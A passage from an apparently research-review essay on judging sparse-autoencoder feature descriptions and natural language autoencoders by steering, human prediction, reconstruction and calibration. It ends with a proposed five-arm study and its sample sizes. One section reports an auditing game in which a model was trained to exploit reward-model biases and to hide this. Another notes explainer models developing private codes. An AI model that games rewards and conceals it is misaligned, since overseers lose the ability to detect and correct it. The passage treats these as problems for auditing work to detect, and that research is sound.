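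The difference also depends on where in the network a feature is. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, using the same calculation as VocabProj to find each feature's favoured tokens. In the first half of the network, features tended to activate on their favoured tokens, but steering the model by turning a feature up rarely made it produce those tokens. In the last third, features tended to promote their favoured tokens without activating on them.

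One early feature activates on the word "primary". Turning it up a little had no noticeable effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a later feature made the model write fluently about hair, although the feature's activating tokens didn't include "hair". In a test of predicted activations, "primary" would score well as a description of the first feature and "hair" would score poorly as a description of the second, even though "hair" is more useful to someone who wants to change the model's text.

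### Steering at more than one strength

Even a test that changes the model's output can mislead if it uses only one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied both the strength and the number of features they changed. They replaced the model's internal state h with

h + c · w

where w is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A positive c turns the feature up, and a negative c turns it down.

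They labelled one feature of Alibaba's Qwen3 "AI self-disclaimer" because it activated on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have produced at least as many disclaimers. Instead, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4% when it was steered at c = +500, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only 12 of 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so the change is partly a breakdown in the model's writing.

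A similar feature in Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result. When the feature was turned down to c = −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, and answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal. A reader of the label would expect fewer disclaimers, but nothing in the label suggests the switch to "we".

The researchers also turned down three Qwen features together. At that strength, turning down only the top-ranked one left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Turning down all three kept the format but replaced some of the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. One recipe for tomato soup listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Random changes that distorted the internal state by a similar amount produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Turning down five other sets of three features produced none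 in 360, though it damaged the text in other ways. A reader with an accurate description of each feature could not have predicted that turning down all three would produce these codes.

It isn't clear how common such cases are. The researchers tested 50 Qwen features for changes like the one in the disclaimer feature and found no further clear example, but at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was already breaking down. They also labelled the features from their own collection of model answers, and a larger one might have produced better labels. The comparison between one feature and three held up only partly on a third model, Llama 3.1. Nobody rated the steered text by hand, so the researchers judged its coherence only with automated measures, such as how often phrases repeat.

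### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If descriptions that predict activations are also a good guide to effects, SAEs whose features are easier to describe should be better for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* tested this on its 90 SAEs. It measured interpretability with an automated detection test. To measure steering, it used a language model to rate whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

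The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 features active on each token, and it disappeared among those with several hundred.

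The researchers then selected the features that most changed how sure the model was of its next token, which at least roughly doubled the steering scores. Interpretability had almost no relation to the size of this improvement (τ of −0.07, with an interval that includes zero). They conclude that interpretability doesn't matter, and may even be a drawback, for the features that steer best. The result doesn't establish this, because they measured the percentage improvement over each SAE's own starting score, and an SAE that starts low has more room to improve. Interpretability could still be related to the final steering score.

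The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a poorly described one in the same SAE. Having people instead of a language model predict the activations might change the interpretability scores, but the scores still wouldn't measure steering. People would have to predict what happens when a feature is turned up or down.

### Asking people about interventions

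In an appendix to their study of output descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three graduate students the same task as the judge model, with 100 features. Each student read a VocabProj description and chose which of three sets of text came from changing that feature. This tested with people whether written feature descriptions match a language model's output, though the students chose from existing text and didn't have to predict it. The researchers wanted to check whether a model could replace human judges. They had no group without descriptions, and they report how the model compared with the students but not how often the students were right.

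The researchers concluded that the model did better than the students, and suggested that people find it hard to notice small changes across many texts. The design may have made this harder than necessary. For every feature, a student had to compare three sets of 12 short texts. Half of the texts came from pushing the feature in the negative direction, which often removes any sign of what the description mentions. In the researchers' example, a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions" produces text about epidemics and crises when pushed in the positive direction, and about films and software when pushed in the negative direction.

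Six graduate students also rated how well descriptions of 100 features fit the activating inputs and the steered text. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automated tests. MaxAct did better on inputs, VocabProj did better on outputs, though by less than expected, and the combined descriptions did best on both. MaxAct had an advantage on inputs because its descriptions came from the same examples the students saw. Liu and colleagues had two researchers rate 40 of their explanations of how a feature's inputs relate to its effect. The ratings agreed closely with a model's scores (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78), but the raters made no predictions.

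The counterfactual test proposed earlier, with one prompt and a choice between two answers, would be simpler, as long as people also knew the direction and strength of the change. For the Gemma disclaimer feature, one answer might drop the disclaimer but still use "I", while the other uses "we". Someone who knew only the label "AI self-disclaimer" would have no reason to choose the answer with "we". If they also read in the description that turning the feature down makes the model use "we", they could choose correctly.

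## Arguments for and against human prediction as the gold standard

Causal tests can reveal effects of a unit that nobody would learn about by predicting its activations. So it is not obvious that human prediction should be the gold standard, the measurement researchers use to check cheaper ones.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by whether people take part and how closely the task resembles real use.

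| Level | People | Task | Example with feature descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Yes | Real | An auditor uses descriptions to find a fault in a model |
| Human-grounded | Yes | Simplified | A reader predicts which passages activate a feature |
| Functionally grounded | No | Proxy | A language model predicts the activations |

Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and asking people which of two explanations is better all belong to the middle level. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the last of these "binary forced choice", although people are choosing between explanations, not inputs.

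Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a test on the real task the best evidence that an explanation works. Simplified tasks are for when the intended users are hard to recruit, or when researchers want to know about explanations in general. Proxies suit methods that are still immature, or kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. In this scheme, human prediction is the standard for automated scores, but it is also a substitute for testing on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the question of which simplified tasks keep the essentials of the real ones as an open problem, and it is still open for feature descriptions.

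### The case for human prediction

The simplest argument for human prediction as the gold standard is that explanations are for people. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. By that definition, a description that no person can use has failed, even if a program scores well with it.

Klindt and colleagues call interpretability "intimately tied to human judgment". They cite a long line of philosophical work concluding that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions. Wittgenstein's example is "game", because no list of properties fits all games and nothing else. If this is right, no formula can decide whether a feature stands for a meaningful concept, and the only way to find out is to see whether people recognise one.

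This argument is stronger for some descriptions than for others. A ten-line program can check, without human judgement, whether a feature fires on "stop" after "don't". But a program can't check "fires on sarcastic remarks" until someone decides which remarks are sarcastic. That decision depends on how competent readers use the word, so human reading is part of what such a description means.

The argument supports ratings as much as prediction, since both rely on people. Prediction has an advantage because the recorded activation can prove an answer wrong.

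### Objections and replies

Human scores depend on the reader's effort as well as on the explanation. If 30% of answers are random clicks, a description that would raise attentive readers' accuracy by 10 points raises the measured average by only 7. Random assignment to groups keeps comparisons between descriptions fair if carelessness hurts every description equally. Carelessness may not do so, because hurrying probably hurts readers of long descriptions more than readers of short ones.

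Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict how changes to the prompt would affect that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The quality of an explanation may always depend on who reads it. Researchers can still measure how much an explanation helps a particular group, provided they report who was in it.

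Another objection is that people do badly with explanations that are accurate but complicated, as they did when Arora and colleagues showed them the exact weights of a simple classifier. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* distinguishes studies in which researchers know that the explanation contains everything needed for a perfect score, as a complete set of if-then rules does, from studies in which they don't. In the first kind, any mistakes come from the reader. In the second, a low score could come from the reader or from information missing from the explanation.

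The programs in that study can help resolve the ambiguity. A program trained on the participants' task estimates how much useful information an explanation contains, and the gap between its accuracy and people's shows how much of that information people miss. The researchers intended such programs for choosing which explanations to test on people, and did not expect their scores to match human scores. The program's result is better evidence of whether a description is accurate, but a low human score correctly counts against the claim that the description helps people.

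People can also predict correctly without understanding the network. They may match test images to the reference images by colour, or guess a model's answer because they know the subject. Better test items and a no-explanation baseline remove much of this problem. The description "fires on legal citations" covers only which inputs activate a feature, so someone who predicts this correctly over a wide range of inputs has understood the whole description. They have not learned why the network has the feature or what it does with it.

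A more practical objection is that the readers who matter may be auditors or other models, rather than the students and online workers in experiments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few paragraphs about a model's entire internal state at one token, not just a single unit. Researchers read some of this text, and AI agents read it in other experiments.

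One response is to run the prediction test on whoever will use the explanation. If that is an AI agent, human accuracy is irrelevant to judging how well the agent works. But a person who has to approve a model's release may want to check the agent's reports, and can do so only if the explanations mean the same thing to both of them.

Finally, no human study can cover millions of features, but a random sample is enough to evaluate a method of writing descriptions. The precision of an average depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of features the sample was drawn from. If the gain from a description varies between features with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 400 randomly chosen features are enough to estimate the average gain to within about 2 points, ignoring error in measuring each feature's gain. This is true whether the dictionary has 100,000 features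 or 16 million. Researchers still need an automated score to identify bad descriptions outside the sample.

### Rebuilding activations from the explanation

One alternative is to test the explanation on the network itself, as OpenAI's ablation score did by replacing a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. This method avoids human participants, but it still needs a reader to turn the description into predicted activations, and OpenAI used GPT-4 for that.

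An NLA trains the reader along with the writer. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the internal state h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many tokens and h̄ is the average internal state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

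They also used the reconstructor for a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA text suggested it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt the internal state from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real state. About half the time, the model ended the line with something that fitted the edit, such as "mouse". This is good evidence that the text captured something the model was using, but the test covered only one theme, and the text made many other claims.

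A high reconstruction score does not show that those other claims are true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a published NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative:

dependence on a claim = score with the original text − score with the claim changed

The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims changed the score by more than 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. It detected only 28% of topics in a check using topics that the internal state did contain. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it mostly reflects the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that their explanations often got details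 wrong, and they recommend reading them for themes.

A reconstruction score can also miss differences between explanations because the reconstructor gives only a single best guess. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that two texts can imply different sets of possible states and still earn the same reward. For example, suppose an activation is a single number. One text implies that it is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Another implies that it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, with equal probability. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, but a reader of the first text would know that the activation is never 0, while a reader of the second would expect 0 most of the time.

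Worse, the two models can develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the real object is a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". Dingeto tested small models on artificial texts whose true content was known, and such codes developed in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their NLAs, whose scores dropped only slightly when the descriptions were paraphrased or translated into French. A human prediction test would catch a code because a person would take "mirror" literally and make the wrong prediction.

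Even a close reconstruction may not preserve what the model does. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined modules that edit a model's internal state to imitate the effect of a different prompt. It found signs that closely matching the state was not enough to reproduce the model's answers to that prompt.

### Finding a fault in a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim rank success on a real task as the highest standard. For interpretability tools, a common test of this kind is the auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden fault and see whether an investigator can find it.

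Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about the biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data. SAE features did not reliably help, because they showed individual biases but not what connected them.

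Tests like this measure the reader's skill as well as the quality of the explanations, which is the same problem critics see in human prediction. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group assumed that the fault came from later training and looked there. The effect of reader skill is harder to average out here because the test used one fault in one model.

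Success at auditing also doesn't guarantee success at prediction. Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

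NLAs, SAEs and a third tool that answers questions about a model's internal state had all helped in auditing games, but none improved these predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. NLA text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

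Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault is easier to find because it shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is already in the prompt. They also reviewed four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to explain a model's behaviour, and concluded that Claude could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A real task therefore needs a no-explanation baseline as much as a prediction task does.

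The standards can even move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked about nine abilities that an auditor might want as NLAs were trained. All of them improved at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving while the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique a model had used on a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing think that information more useful for reconstruction may displace information useful to an auditor in the text. None of these experiments had human readers, so they can't show which standard human prediction would agree with.

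### Calibrating a model's score on human answers

In the third alternative, a language model makes most of the predictions, and researchers correct its results with a smaller number of human answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine this approach for behavioural experiments in general. They distinguish it from simple substitution, in which researchers show that a model resembles people in some cases and then use it alone in others.

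Replacing people with a model is risky even when the model is usually right, because its errors can differ between the groups in an experiment. Suppose a model overstates people's accuracy by 2 points when there is no description and by 10 points when there is one. A true gain of 7 points would then look like 15. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. In a comparison across 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

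Calibration avoids this by having people and the model answer some of the same questions. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the average human result as

estimate = H − λ (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average human result on n shared questions, M₁ is the model's average on those same questions, and M₂ is the model's average on N other questions that people never see. λ sets how much weight the model's results get, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

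For example, suppose people are right on 67% of 1,000 shared trials, while the model is right on 75% of those and 71% of 20,000 others. The shared trials seem easier than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate for people falls to 67 − (75 − 71) = 63%. The model can be much better or worse than people without biasing the result, because only the difference between its two averages matters. The method requires that both sets of trials come from the same population and that the model never trained on the answers.

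So far, it has saved few participants. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human answers, an improvement of about 13%. Two large social surveys gained up to 14%. The standard variance formula for the method shows why:

effective number of human answers = n / [1 − r² N/(n + N)]

where r is the correlation between human and model answers to the same question. The moral-dilemma result corresponds to an r of about 0.35. With the same numbers of answers, an r of 0.6 would add 49%, and an r of 0.8 would add 139%.

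Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when people label text or images, because people disagree less about such labels than about moral questions. Applying a description to a passage is closer to labelling than to giving an opinion, so feature studies might also see larger gains. Finding out would require people and a model to do the same trials.

The formula gives an average over many descriptions. To correct the score of one particular description, researchers could use the shared trials to learn where the model goes wrong:

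b(x) = average of (model's result − human result) for cases like x

and subtract b(x) from the model's result on new cases. Here x might include the length of the description or whether it contains a negation. If Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplies long descriptions that people understand, as it seems to have done with the experts' descriptions, this would raise their scores. The correction is only as good as the estimate of b(x), and by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate it well, they may have enough to do without the model.

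Calibration is less of a rival to human prediction than the other two standards, because what it estimates is how people would have done.

### A five-arm study

An experiment that randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups could show whether written descriptions help people predict what a language model's features respond to, which none of these alternatives can do. On every trial, the participant would see two new passages and choose the one they think activates the feature more.

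| Arm | What participants see before choosing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the two test passages |
| Examples | Activating passages with the activating words marked |
| Explanation | The written description |
| Both | The description and the examples |
| Wrong explanation | The description of another feature from the same layer |

The gain is how much better readers predict the network's behavior with the explanation than with nothing. Giving some readers a wrong explanation shows how much of that gain comes from reading any description at all. Comparing readers who get both the explanation and example passages with readers who get only the examples shows whether a description adds anything to the passages researchers can already look at.

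The choice of test passages matters most. At least half the pairs should contain a near miss, a passage that a sensible reader might expect to activate the feature but that doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to find near misses. They took their wrong answers from explanations that an AI investigator had found promising enough to test but that had failed, so the wrong answers were plausible. An investigator could likewise propose several descriptions of a feature, look for passages where they imply different activations, and record the actual activations. Near misses drawn only from the description under test would expose its faults but not those of competing descriptions.

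Karvonen and colleagues also discarded edits with middling effects, which gives every question a clear answer. A feature study should still keep some weakly activating passages and report them separately, because descriptions tend to be least reliable on those passages.

Earlier experiments suggest two precautions. Hong and Roth told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer rather than what they believed, and the instructions here should make it just as clear that the question is about the feature. Poché and colleagues recommend a baseline that deliberately gives away the answer, to show how high participants can score for the wrong reason. The test passages should also differ from those in the description and the examples.

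The study should include both interpretability researchers and people with no background in the subject. Experts might know that features often respond to a single token, and so predict better from the same description. A language model should also do every trial, because calibration requires human and model answers to the same questions.

To find out whether prediction deserves to be the standard, researchers would have to add a real task. They could give other participants the same descriptions and ask them to find a fault in the model. If the descriptions that most improved prediction also helped participants find the most faults, prediction would be a reasonable, simpler substitute for the real task.

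### How many participants it would need

Suppose people choose correctly 60% of the time with no explanation and 67% with one. These are the scores without reference images and with synthetic ones in the 2021 patch experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. With p₁ = 0.67 and p₂ = 0.60, this is 7.84 × 0.461 / 0.0049, or about 740.

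Trials by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from such differences. If each person does m trials, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 trials per person and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 1,440 trials, or 72 people, so the five arms need 360 people. The value of ρ is an assumption, and the number of people needed is sensitive to it.

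| Trials per person | ρ | Trials per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | about 1,440 | 72 |
| 20 | 0.10 | about 2,150 | 107 |
| 40 | 0.05 | about 2,180 | 55 |

If the researchers plan four comparisons and tighten the significance level to allow for them, they need about 100 people per arm instead of 72. Testing experts and lay readers separately doubles the total. The researchers can recruit lay readers online, but 360 interpretability researchers would be very hard to find, so the experts might take part in only two or three of the arms.

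A study needs enough features as well as enough people, because if all 1,440 trials in an arm concerned the same ten features, the result might not hold for others. With 100 features and the 20-point spread assumed earlier, differences between features would add about 2 points of uncertainty (one standard error) to the average gain. Each feature would then get only about 14 answers per arm, so the accuracy of people's answers about it would be uncertain by about 13 points. A study of this size could show whether a method of writing descriptions helps people, but not whether any single description does.
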